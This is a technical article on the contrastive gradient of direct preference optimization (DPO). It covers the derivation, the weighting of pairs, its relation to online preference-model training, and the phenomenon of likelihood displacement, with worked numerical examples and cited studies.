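# The contrastive gradient of DPO and its relation to preference-model gradients in online alignment

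## Preferences, policies and the DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on comparisons. Each training example has a prompt and two responses, one of which a rater preferred, and training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to get the result of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF starts with a model already trained on example responses, fits a second network (the reward model) that gives each response a single score, and then uses reinforcement learning to train the original model to produce high-scoring responses. DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Its single loss function takes log-probabilities, which any language model can supply. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment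 Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

In a related family of methods, the language model generates both responses during training and a trained preference model compares them. The natural objective is the win rate, which is how often the model's responses beat those of an opponent. Its gradient, the direction in which a training step moves the model's parameters, can take the same contrastive form as DPO's, raising the probability of one response and lowering that of the other. Whether the two gradients are the same depends on definitions that are easy to confuse.

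### Policies and the reference policy

A language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). The model is therefore a policy, π, which gives a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y for each prompt x. Because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) drops x and writes π(y), which doesn't change the mathematics.

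The score vector of a response y is the gradient of log π(y) with respect to the network's parameters, so a small step along it makes y more likely. The probabilities of all responses sum to one, so the other responses together lose whatever probability y gains. For the same reason, the probability-weighted average of the score vectors is zero. The score difference, Δ, is the score vector of y minus that of y′. A small step along Δ raises the ratio of π(y) to π(y′).

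Nearly every method of this kind also ties the policy to a reference policy, π_ref, usually the model as it stood before preference training began. The tie is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(π, π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. A coefficient, written β in DPO, sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, a reward model is accurate only near the sort of text it was trained on, so a policy that moves far from that text can get high scores for bad responses. Second, without a penalty the policy tends to collapse onto a few high-reward answers. They used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

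### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

The preference probability, p(y≻y′), is the chance that a rater prefers y to y′. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, take it to be the probability that a human chosen at random prefers y, so that disagreement between people is part of the quantity and not an error in it. One of the two responses has to win, hence

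p(y≻y′) + p(y′≻y) = 1.

People often disagree about which of two responses is better. Rafailov and colleagues asked volunteers to judge pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Two people agreed 65% of the time when comparing a DPO summary with one from a model trained by reinforcement learning, and 87% of the time when comparing two summaries from the reinforcement-learning model, one sampled with much more randomness. If all pairs in a group had the same preference probability and raters judged independently, those rates would correspond to probabilities of about 0.77 and 0.93. The conversion is rough because real pairs vary, but it shows that preference probabilities are normally well short of certainty.

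Nobody observes p directly. A preference model is a trained network that takes both responses as input and estimates p. Munos and colleagues train it on single human choices with a cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for predicting a yes-or-no label. They show that, although each label records only which response was chosen, the best possible fit equals the true probability, given unlimited data and a flexible enough network. With finite data the estimate can be wrong, especially for kinds of response that rarely appeared in the comparisons.

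The third quantity is the duel outcome, z, which is 1 if y wins a single comparison and 0 if y′ wins. Calandriello and colleagues model it as a random draw in which y wins with probability p(y≻y′). Over many duels z averages to p, but a single z can be far from p. When raters are evenly split, p is 0.5 and a good preference model outputs something close to 0.5, but z is still either 0 or 1 in each duel.

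### The Bradley–Terry model

DPO rests on an assumption about where preference probabilities come from. The Bradley–Terry model gives each response y a reward r(y), a single number, and sets

p(y≻y′) = σ( r(y) − r(y′) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 1/2. In chess, likewise, the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Predictions depend only on gaps, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change them.

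The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent every set of preferences. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues) describes replacing pairwise preferences with pointwise rewards as one of two approximations on which RLHF relies. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test of whether preferences fit the model. The test adds up the log-odds of each preference, log( p / (1 − p) ), around any three responses: y₁ against y₂, then y₂ against y₃, then y₃ against y₁. Under Bradley–Terry the log-odds are reward differences, so the sum is zero. Conversely, if the sum is zero for every triple, some reward function reproduces all the preferences.

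Cyclic preferences fail the test, and a population's pooled preferences can be cyclic even when no individual's are. In an example from Munos and colleagues, a third of raters prefer y₂ to y₁, a third prefer y₁ to y₃ and a third prefer y₃ to y₂, with each group indifferent about the other two pairs. In the pooled preferences, y₂ beats y₁, y₁ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₂, each with probability 2/3. Preferences that give a consistent ranking can also fail. Suppose y₁ beats y₂ with probability 0.8 and y₂ beats y₃ with probability 0.8. Bradley–Terry then requires y₁ to beat y₃ with probability 16/17, or about 0.94, so if raters choose y₁ over y₃ only 80% of the time, no reward function fits.

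### From a reward to the DPO loss

The derivation starts from the goal of RLHF, which is to find the policy that earns the most reward after paying the KL penalty. Writing E_{y∼π} for the average over responses drawn from π, the objective to maximise is

E_{y∼π}[ r(y) ] − β KL(π, π_ref).

This has an exact solution. Both terms are averages over π, so they combine into one average of r(y) − β log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ). Now define a new policy by multiplying each reference probability by exp( r(y)/β ) and rescaling:

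π_r(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, with Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ).

The normalising constant Z makes the probabilities sum to one. In terms of π_r the whole objective becomes

β log Z − β KL(π, π_r).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only at π = π_r. So π_r is the unique optimum. It is hard to use in practice because Z is a sum over every possible response, and Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating Z takes a lot of computation.

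Their next move is to read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log( π_r(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z.

Any reward can therefore be expressed through the policy that is optimal for it. The awkward constant is still there, but Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, and β log Z is the same for both responses to a prompt. In the last step it cancels:

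p(y≻y′) = σ( β log( π_r(y)/π_ref(y) ) − β log( π_r(y′)/π_ref(y′) ) ).

What remains is a formula for human preferences that contains two policies and no reward. Put the policy in training, π, where π_r stands, and ask it to make the observed choices as probable as possible. With y_w for the winner of a comparison and y_l for the loser, the DPO loss is the average over the dataset of

−log σ( β log( π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w) ) − β log( π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l) ) ).

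Two abbreviations shorten this. The log-ratio difference is

h = log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) − log( π(y′)/π_ref(y′) ),

which measures how far the policy has moved towards y over y′ since it left the reference. The implicit margin is s = βh, the reward gap that DPO reads off the policy. For a pair whose winner is y, the loss is just −log σ(s). When training starts at π = π_ref, every h and every s is zero, and the policy's implied prediction for every pair is 1/2.

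The probability that DPO predicts from the policy, σ(s), is distinct from the preference probability and the observed label, and Wills and colleagues give each its own symbol. They also point out that σ(s) > 1/2 means the ratio of π(y) to π(y′) is higher than under the reference policy. The policy may still be more likely to generate y′ than y.

The same loss can be written for an unsorted pair, with the duel outcome in it:

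−z log σ(s) − (1 − z) log σ(−s).

Over many duels on the same pair, z averages to p, and the loss is smallest when σ(s) = p. DPO is thus a kind of probability fitting, since a policy that minimises the loss matches its margin to the log-odds of the preference rather than pushing the winner as high as possible. When a pair has only one recorded outcome, however, the loss on that pair keeps falling as s grows.

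The derivation requires β to be positive and π_ref to give every response nonzero probability, so that the ratios are defined. The policy must also be able to represent π_r, and preferences must fit Bradley–Terry. If preferences do not fit, a larger network does not help, according to Wills and colleagues, because every margin s is a difference of two per-response numbers, so the margins around any triple sum to zero. The derivation shows only that RLHF and DPO share an optimum. Their updates on the way there may be quite different, so their gradients must be compared separately.

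### Offline and online training

DPO, as Rafailov and colleagues first described it, learns offline from a fixed dataset of comparisons, and the responses need not come from the model being trained. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) counts this as an advantage, since the DPO loss does not depend on how the samples were generated. Lambert reports that for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the preferred responses came from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected ones from a far smaller model, Qwen 3 0.6B.

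Online training samples responses from the current policy throughout training, and a preference model or some other judge labels each new pair. The loss can stay the same as in offline training, but the distribution of pairs changes with the policy. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) attributes much of the gap in results between online and offline training to this difference.

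In online training, the parameters affect the average loss through both the log-probabilities inside h and the choice of which pairs are sampled. Online DPO and its relatives differentiate only through the log-probabilities. In their online method, Calandriello and colleagues apply a stop-gradient to the sampling policy to treat it as constant, and write that "we do not differentiate through the data-generation process itself". *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) likewise holds the sampled pairs fixed during each update of online DPO.

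Leaving the sampling out of the DPO gradient is convenient, but it also keeps the policy from lowering its loss by sampling pairs whose labels are easy to predict. The loss measures how badly the policy's margins predict the labels, so easier pairs could reduce it without making the responses better. In contrast, an objective such as the win rate depends on the policy only through the responses it samples. Freezing both responses would leave nothing to differentiate, so the usual practice is to freeze only the opponent.

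### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and training is just about to begin, so that the policy and the reference policy coincide:

| Response | π = π_ref | Reward r |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | log 4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 |

Raters prefer A to B and A to C with probability 0.8 each, and B to C with probability 0.5. The rewards in the table reproduce these probabilities, since σ(log 4) = 4/5 and σ(0) = 1/2. The preferences also pass the triangle test, because the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are log 4, 0 and −log 4, which sum to zero. A perfect preference model would output these same probabilities. The outcome of a duel would be 1 about four times in five for A against B, and about half the time for B against C.

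With β = 1, the closed form for the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r), which is 4 for A and 1 for B and C. The products are 2, 0.3 and 0.2, and dividing them by their sum, Z = 2.5, gives π_r = (0.8, 0.12, 0.08). The margin between A and B is log(0.8/0.5) − log(0.12/0.3) = log 4, which equals the difference in their rewards. B and C both lose probability, but their ratio is still 3 to 2, as in the reference policy, so their margin is zero. B therefore remains more likely than C even though raters like them equally.

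With β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov et al., the factor for A is 4 to the tenth power, a little over a million. The optimal policy then produces B or C less than once in a million responses, although one rater in five would choose either of them over A.

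## Why a DPO update raises one response and lowers the other

Training lowers a loss by moving the parameters a small distance against its gradient. The DPO gradient is a product in which one factor sets the direction of the update and the others set its size.

### Differentiating the loss

For a pair whose winner is y, the loss is −log σ(s), where s is the implicit margin. The parameters affect the loss only through s, so by the chain rule the loss gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to s times the gradient of s.

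The logistic function has the derivative σ′(s) = σ(s)(1 − σ(s)), and 1 − σ(s) = σ(−s). So

d/ds [ −log σ(s) ] = −σ′(s)/σ(s) = −(1 − σ(s)) = −σ(−s).

The margin is β times h, and h contains four log-probabilities, two of which come from the reference policy. Training never changes the reference policy, so those two have zero gradient. The other two give the score difference:

∇s = β( ∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′) ) = βΔ.

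Multiplying the two pieces gives a gradient of −β σ(−s) Δ. The update goes the opposite way, along

β · σ(−s) · Δ.

If y′ wins the comparison instead, y and y′ swap roles and the update is −β σ(s) Δ. The gradient for a whole dataset is the average over its pairs.

Rafailov and colleagues give this formula in the main text of the DPO paper, and Lambert derives it line by line in *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course. The DPO paper's appendix puts the two log-ratios in the wrong order and so gets σ(s) as the weight. That would put the most weight on pairs the policy already orders correctly, so the main text is the better reference for checking the algebra.

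### The weight on each pair

The score difference Δ pushes the policy towards y and away from y′. The factors β and σ(−s) are positive, so they scale the step without reversing it.

The weight σ(−s) is the probability that the implicit reward gives to the wrong order. Lambert labels it "how wrong".

| Implicit margin s | Probability of the observed order, σ(s) | Weight, σ(−s) | Loss, −log σ(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
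| −2 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 2.127 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.127 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Every pair has weight 0.5 at the start of training. The weight never reaches 1, so even a badly misordered pair has less than twice its starting weight. A pair at s = 5 has about 1/75 of its starting weight.

How far the policy has to move before the weight fades depends on β. With β = 0.1, a margin of 2 needs h = 20, which means that the ratio of π(y) to π(y′) has grown by a factor of nearly 500 million. Small changes per token can add up to this factor, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. If each response has 100 tokens, the log-probability only has to rise by 0.1 for each of the winner's tokens and fall by 0.1 for each of the loser's.

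Because s measures only change from the reference policy, the weight can become small while the policy still makes the loser more likely than the winner. Suppose the reference policy makes the loser 1,000 times as likely as the winner, and β = 1. At s = 2, the weight has fallen to 0.12, but the loser is still about 135 times as likely. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) describes this as a weak-gradient problem that depends on the quality of the reference policy.

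A large weight means that the policy's implicit reward ranks the two responses in the opposite order to the label. The update is equally strong whether the policy or the label is wrong. Houliston, Pace and colleagues argue in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) that this makes DPO sensitive to mislabelled and ambiguous pairs. Their method shrinks the gradient on pairs for which the rewards from a set of separately trained reward models are uncertain. It did better overall than plain DPO in tests with GPT-2 Medium, a small model by 2024 standards.

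### What "contrastive" means

DPO's loss is contrastive in that it depends on the log-probabilities of the two responses only through their difference. Adding the same number to both log-probabilities leaves the loss unchanged, so its derivatives with respect to them must sum to zero. The derivative is −β σ(−s) with respect to log π(y), for the winner, and +β σ(−s) with respect to log π(y′), for the loser.

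Anything the two score vectors share therefore has no effect on the update. If the score vector of y is c + a and that of y′ is c + b, where c is the shared part, then c cancels and the difference Δ is a − b.

The score vector of a response is the sum of the score vectors of its tokens, each computed given the text before that token. When two responses to the same prompt begin with the same words, those words contribute identical terms to both sums, and the terms cancel in the DPO update. Tuan and Wang (2024), in *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples*, use the pair "I'm doing great today" and "I'm doing great yesterday", for which the whole update comes from the last word. After two responses diverge, a word that appears in both has a different context in each, so its contributions cancel only to the extent that the network handles the two contexts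 alike.

The term "contrastive" has another use in machine learning. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar inputs similar internal representations. Tuan and Wang distinguish it from methods such as DPO, which directly change a model's output probabilities.

### A softmax with one free logit per response

The simplest policy on which to see all this has one adjustable number, a logit z(y), for each response. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

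π(y) = exp( z(y) ) / Σ_k exp( z(k) ).

Suppose that each logit changes by a small amount δ(y). To first order, log π(y) changes by

δ(y) − Σ_k π(k) δ(k),

which is the response's own change minus the policy's average change. The subtraction keeps the probabilities summing to one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) writes the same step as a matrix, I − 1πᵀ, in a formula that it takes from Ren and Sutherland's work on learning dynamics.

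In this model, the score vector of a response is a vector with 1 in that response's place and 0 elsewhere, minus the vector of all the probabilities. The probabilities are the same in both score vectors, so they cancel in the difference Δ, which is +1 for the winner's logit, −1 for the loser's and 0 for every other.

Now take the three responses of the earlier example, with π = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and let A beat B. A unit step along Δ changes the logits of A, B and C by +1, −1 and 0. The average change is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and subtracting it from each gives the changes in log π:

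| Preference | log π(A) | log π(B) | log π(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | +0.8 | −1.2 | −0.2 |
| B over A | −0.8 | +1.2 | +0.2 |

These figures are rates, valid for small steps. The DPO update multiplies them by β σ(−s) and the learning rate. At the start of training, σ(−s) = 0.5, so with β = 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, log π(A) rises by 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.004.

The winner rises in this model whatever the probabilities are. Its logit changes by +1 and the average change is π(w) − π(l), with w for the winner and l for the loser, so log π(w) changes by

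1 − π(w) + π(l).

If each response has its own logit, a small DPO update changes the preferred response's log-probability, log π(w), in proportion to 1 − π(w) + π(l). This is positive because π(w) is at most 1 and π(l) is positive. The update changes the rejected response's log-probability, log π(l), in proportion to −1 − π(w) + π(l), which is negative because π(l) is at most 1 and π(w) is positive. In a real network all responses share parameters, so the preferred response's probability can fall.

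The update also changes the probability of C, which is outside the compared pair. C's logit stays the same, but the softmax denominator changes. Because A is more likely than B, raising A's logit adds more to the denominator than lowering B's removes, so C's probability falls. In general, the log-probability of a response outside the pair changes by π(l) − π(w). It falls if the winner is more likely than the loser, rises if the loser is more likely, and stays the same only if they are equally likely. The probabilities of all responses outside the pair change by the same factor, so their ratios stay fixed.

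Tuan and Wang conclude that DPO only moves probability between the two tokens it compares and leaves the probabilities of other tokens unchanged. Their calculation gives an approximately zero gradient for the other tokens' logits, as in the example, but those tokens' probabilities can still change because the softmax normalizes over all the logits.

*Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (Ma, Shi et al., 2025) extends the calculation to a whole pass over a dataset, assuming that training on one logit hardly changes the others. The relative change in a response's probability is then proportional to the net push from all of its comparisons, minus the average net push under the policy. A response that wins more comparisons than it loses can therefore still become less likely if more probable responses have a stronger net push.

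### Training on winners alone

A simpler way to use comparisons is to discard the losers and fine-tune on the winners with the loss −log π(y). The update direction is then the winner's score vector, with a constant weight of 1. The next table splits the DPO direction from the example into its two halves.

| Unit step | log π(A) | log π(B) | log π(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise A (score vector of A) | +0.38 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
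| Lower B (minus the score vector of B) | +0.42 | −0.78 | +0.12 |
| Both (Δ) | +0.80 | −1.20 | −0.20 |

Fine-tuning on A lowers the log-probabilities of B and C by similar amounts. B's falls slightly more because B started out more likely, not because it lost to A. The fine-tuning update would have been the same if A had beaten C instead. Under DPO, a win for A over C would change the log-probabilities of A, B and C by +0.7, −0.3 and −1.3, so most of the decrease would be in C's.

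Winner-only training doesn't cancel the gradient from text the two responses share, either. If both begin with the same sentence, training on the winner makes that sentence more likely, which also pushes up the loser's probability. In their 2023 summarisation experiments, Rafailov and colleagues found that fine-tuning on preferred summaries did not significantly improve on the model they started with.

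In winner-only training, the derivative of −log π(y) with respect to the winner's logit has size 1 − π(y), so this derivative shrinks toward zero as π(y) approaches 1.

### Dropping the weight

Another alternative keeps both halves of the update but drops the weight. The loss is −log π(y) + log π(y′), so the update direction is Δ no matter how far apart the two responses already are.

Rafailov and colleagues tried this in 2023 under the name "unlikelihood", with an optional coefficient to reduce the weight on lowering the loser's likelihood. They used it as a baseline in their experiment on film-review sentiment, but left it out of the summarisation and dialogue experiments because its responses were generally meaningless. Two sample summaries of Reddit posts in their appendix break down into long runs of the word "when". They attributed this failure to minimising the loser's likelihood without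 constraint.

The DPO paper's unlikelihood baseline takes its name from *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) but uses a different loss. For each unwanted token with probability p, the 2019 loss adds −log(1 − p), as *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) sets out. The derivative of that term with respect to the token's logit is p, so the downward push on the logit shrinks toward zero as the token becomes less probable. The DPO paper's baseline instead adds log p, whose derivative is 1 − p, so the push grows as the token becomes less probable. This loss also has no lower bound, since log p falls without limit as p approaches zero. The baseline's collapse in 2023 is therefore evidence against only the unbounded version.

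*As Simple as Fine-Tuning* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2024) traces the collapse to this feedback, in which each fall in the loser's probability speeds up the next. DPO's weight counteracts the feedback by shrinking as the gap between winner and loser grows. Suppose training repeats one pair in very small steps in the free-logit model. Without the weight, the gap grows at a constant speed, so moving s from 2 to 5 takes 1.5 times as many steps as moving it from 0 to 2. With DPO's weight, it takes about 17 times as many. The gap keeps growing, but its growth becomes logarithmic.

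The weight does little to slow the update when β is small or the responses are nearly identical. As long as h is small compared with 1/β, the weight stays close to 1/2, and DPO is approximately the unweighted update multiplied by β/2. Mao and colleagues point to mathematical datasets, where two solutions may differ by a single token. In their example, the correct token has probability 0.8 and the wrong one 0.05. If the reference policy gives the two equal probability, h is log 16, or about 2.8. With β = 0.1, the weight is still 0.43, although the correct token is already 16 times as likely. They attribute DPO's instability on such data to this small reduction in the weight.

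The comparison with unlikelihood doesn't isolate the effect of the logistic weight, because removing the weight also removes the reference policy, which enters DPO's gradient only through s. Other weights can also limit the update. Mao and colleagues list SLiC-HF, whose weight is 1 until the winner's log-probability exceeds the loser's by a set amount and 0 from then on.

### Equal coefficients and unequal effects

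The winner's probability can rise by a different amount than the loser's falls, even though their coefficients are equal and opposite. In the example, multiplying each response's change in log π by its probability gives +0.40 for A, −0.36 for B and −0.04 for C.

Several papers describe DPO's gradient as imbalanced. The derivative of the loss is −β σ(−s)/π(w) with respect to π(w) and +β σ(−s)/π(l) with respect to π(l), so the first is π(l)/π(w) times the size of the second. In *AdaDPO*, Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) give an example where the winner has probability 0.10 and the loser 0.02, which makes the winner's derivative a fifth the size of the loser's. Ma and colleagues call this imbalance the root cause of DPO's limitations. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024) concludes from a similar analysis that DPO lowers the probability of dispreferred responses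 faster than it raises that of preferred ones.

The algebra is correct, but a derivative with respect to a probability measures what would happen if that probability could move by itself. Training moves parameters, and the same step in a logit moves a small probability less than a moderate one. The two effects offset each other. In the case from Chen and colleagues, with free logits, log π changes by +0.92 for the winner and −1.08 for the loser. The winner therefore gains 0.092 in probability per unit step and the loser gives up only 0.022, with the remaining 0.070 coming from responses outside the pair. In relative terms the loser does fall faster than the winner rises, but in absolute terms the winner's gain is more than four times the loser's loss. With free logits, the winner's gain exceeds the loser's loss by

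( π(w) − π(l) )( 1 − π(w) − π(l) ),

which is positive whenever the winner is the likelier of the two and other responses exist.

The same caution applies to claims that the gradient becomes extremely large for unlikely responses. *3D-Properties* (2024) derives an extremely large derivative for a rejected response whose probability is close to zero, but its token-level calculation shows that DPO may not cause numerical instability at that level.

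Chen and colleagues acknowledge that DPO gives the two responses' log-probability gradients coefficients of equal size, and their method, AdaDPO, deliberately makes them unequal. It increases the winner's coefficient as the policy moves towards the winner, up to twice the loser's. In 16 matched pairs of runs on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AdaDPO beat DPO 13 times on AlpacaEval 2's win rate adjusted for response length, and 9 times on the raw win rate. Its best adjusted rate was 48.3%, compared with 46.4% for DPO. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, DPO was slightly ahead, with overlapping confidence intervals. The change may therefore help a little, but with unequal coefficients, whatever the two score vectors share no longer cancels.

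The two pushes can also differ in length. Under a softmax with free logits, the less likely response has the longer score vector, so in the three-response example B's has length 0.88 and A's has length 0.62. In a language model the number of tokens also matters, because a long response sums more token score vectors than a short one. The equal coefficients do not normalise these vectors, so one response can contribute much more than the other to the parameter update.

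## When the preferred response loses probability

A small DPO step always makes the preferred response more likely when each response has its own logit, but in a language model it can lower the log-probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses. This often happens during training, while the loss keeps improving because the rejected response's log-probability falls faster.

### The inner-product condition

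Write g_w and g_l for the score vectors of the winner and the loser. A DPO step moves the parameters by C(g_w − g_l), where C is the learning rate times β σ(−s) and is always positive. To first order, a log-probability changes by the inner product of its score vector with that move:

change in log π(w) ≈ C( ‖g_w‖² − ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ )

change in log π(l) ≈ C( ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ − ‖g_l‖² )

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) derive both formulas in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. They call the effect gradient entanglement, because the change in each response's log-probability depends on the other response's gradient. Subtracting the second line from the first gives C‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative, so the gap between the log-probabilities cannot shrink.

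The winner's log-probability falls when ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ is greater than ‖g_w‖². The loser's must then fall further, since the gap between them is growing. Dividing both sides of the condition by ‖g_w‖‖g_l‖ shows that the cosine between the score vectors must exceed ‖g_w‖/‖g_l‖. Both log-probabilities therefore fall only if the vectors point in similar directions and the loser's vector is longer. If the winner's vector is longer, similar directions can make both log-probabilities rise.

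If g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1), the squared lengths are 1 and 5 and the inner product is 2. In units of C, the winner's log-probability changes by 1 − 2 = −1 and the loser's by 2 − 5 = −3. The gap grows by 2, as intended, but the preferred response becomes less likely. With the label reversed, the new winner's log-probability rises by 3 and the new loser's by 1.

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, claim that DPO also guarantees that the gap between the probabilities themselves never shrinks. But DPO guarantees only that the ratio improves. If the winner has probability 0.9 and the loser 0.05, the same step as in the example lowers the winner's probability by 0.9 units and the loser's by only 0.15, so the gap shrinks.

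### Why the score vectors overlap

The preferred response can lose probability partly because it shares wording with the rejected one. Yuan and colleagues analyse two responses that differ in a single word in the middle. The gradients for the words before it cancel, and at the differing word the update favours the winner's choice. The words after it are the same in both responses but follow different contexts, and the analysis assumes that the network gives them more probability after the winner's word than after the loser's. A less probable word has a longer score vector, so subtracting the loser's score vector from the winner's leaves a net push against each shared word, and the winner's probability falls further when the shared ending is longer.

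Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", the preferred response's log-probability rose. It fell when both responses continued with "sentiment", and fell further when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients for the contrasting words pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the shared words were almost parallel. However, the measured gradients did not violate the inner-product condition in the two cases where the preferred response's log-probability fell. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose. The experiment supports the role of shared wording more strongly than the exact threshold.

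Jian and colleagues tracked both bracketed terms while training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and found closer agreement. The winner's log-probability rose slowly and then declined, and its term likewise went from positive to negative. The loser's term stayed negative throughout.

Overlap between the two gradients is common in ordinary preference data. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) computed ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ for the test pairs of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, with a Llama 3-8B model before preference training. The inner product was positive for 71.4% of pairs, but it must also exceed ‖g_w‖² for the winner's probability to fall. The difference ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ − ‖g_l‖² was negative for 81.7% of pairs, so for nearly one pair in five, a small DPO step on that pair alone would not have lowered the loser's probability.

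Two responses can also overlap without a word in common. A language model computes a token's logit as the inner product of a hidden state, which summarises the text so far, and an output vector belonging to that token. If only the output vectors change, a single-token winner rises just as it does with free logits. Yuan and colleagues prove a result of this kind with the hidden state held fixed. Real training also moves the hidden state, and that part of the step changes log π(w) in proportion to

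⟨W_w − W̄, W_w − W_l⟩,

where W_w and W_l are the two tokens' output vectors and W̄ is the average output vector, weighted by the policy's probabilities. This term can be negative when the two tokens have similar output vectors, and it can outweigh the rest.

### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed that this happens in practice. By their definition, likelihood displacement occurs when the training loss and the average log-probability of preferred responses both fall. In their simplest experiment, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt that called for a one-token answer, such as a question about whether it agreed with a statement. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

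| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred token | Among the tokens that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | " No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

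In the first row, the probability moved to other spellings of the same answer. Razin and colleagues call this kind of displacement benign. They call displacement catastrophic when the responses that gain probability are much worse than the preferred response, as when training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" makes it answer "Yes".

For longer responses, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖², where H_w and H_l are the sums of the hidden states along the winner and the loser. It has the same form as the inner-product condition. To test the score, UltraFeedback pairs were ranked by CHES, and subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking were each used for a separate training run. The winners' probability fell more on subsets with higher CHES scores and rose on low-scoring subsets. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the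 other, did not predict the falls. In high-scoring pairs the loser was often longer than the winner, as one would expect if longer responses add up more hidden states.

"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" reports, as its most serious result, that DPO training meant to encourage refusals made them less frequent. The model to be trained generated two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark. A judge model marked refusals as preferred, and a reward model broke ties. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. For more than 70% of prompts both responses were refusals, so much of the training penalized one refusal in favour of another. The refusal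 rate also fell when the training data contained only pairs of refusals, or only pairs of non-refusals.

The preferred response sometimes gains probability during DPO. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) tracked the likelihoods of held-out response pairs during training. With Pythia-1.4B on the AlpacaFarm dataset, both preferred and rejected responses became less likely. With Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, preferred responses became more likely and rejected ones less likely. They attribute the difference to sufficient model capacity and to UltraFeedback's more distinct pairs, which can match a GPT-4 response with one from GPT-3.5. The runs differed in both model and dataset, so they cannot separate the two explanations.

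A smaller synthetic experiment varied only the number of prompts. It used identity preference optimization (IPO), a paired loss with a squared error in place of DPO's logistic loss. The probability of the preferred responses rose when there were few prompts and fell when there were many. The inner-product formula for a single pair doesn't capture this effect because it leaves out updates from other prompts, which also change the shared parameters.

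Yuan and colleagues found that, on summaries of Reddit posts, the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses rose and fell together from step to step. Both trended upward for Mistral 7B and downward for Llama-3 8B.

### Where the lost probability goes

For any third response z with score vector g_z, the step changes log π(z) by about C⟨g_z, g_w − g_l⟩. The largest relative gains therefore go to the responses whose score vectors have the largest inner product with g_w − g_l, whether or not anyone has judged those responses. For example, "No" and "Never" share much of their meaning, so subtracting one output vector from the other removes much of their shared negative meaning, and the difference can point towards "Yes".

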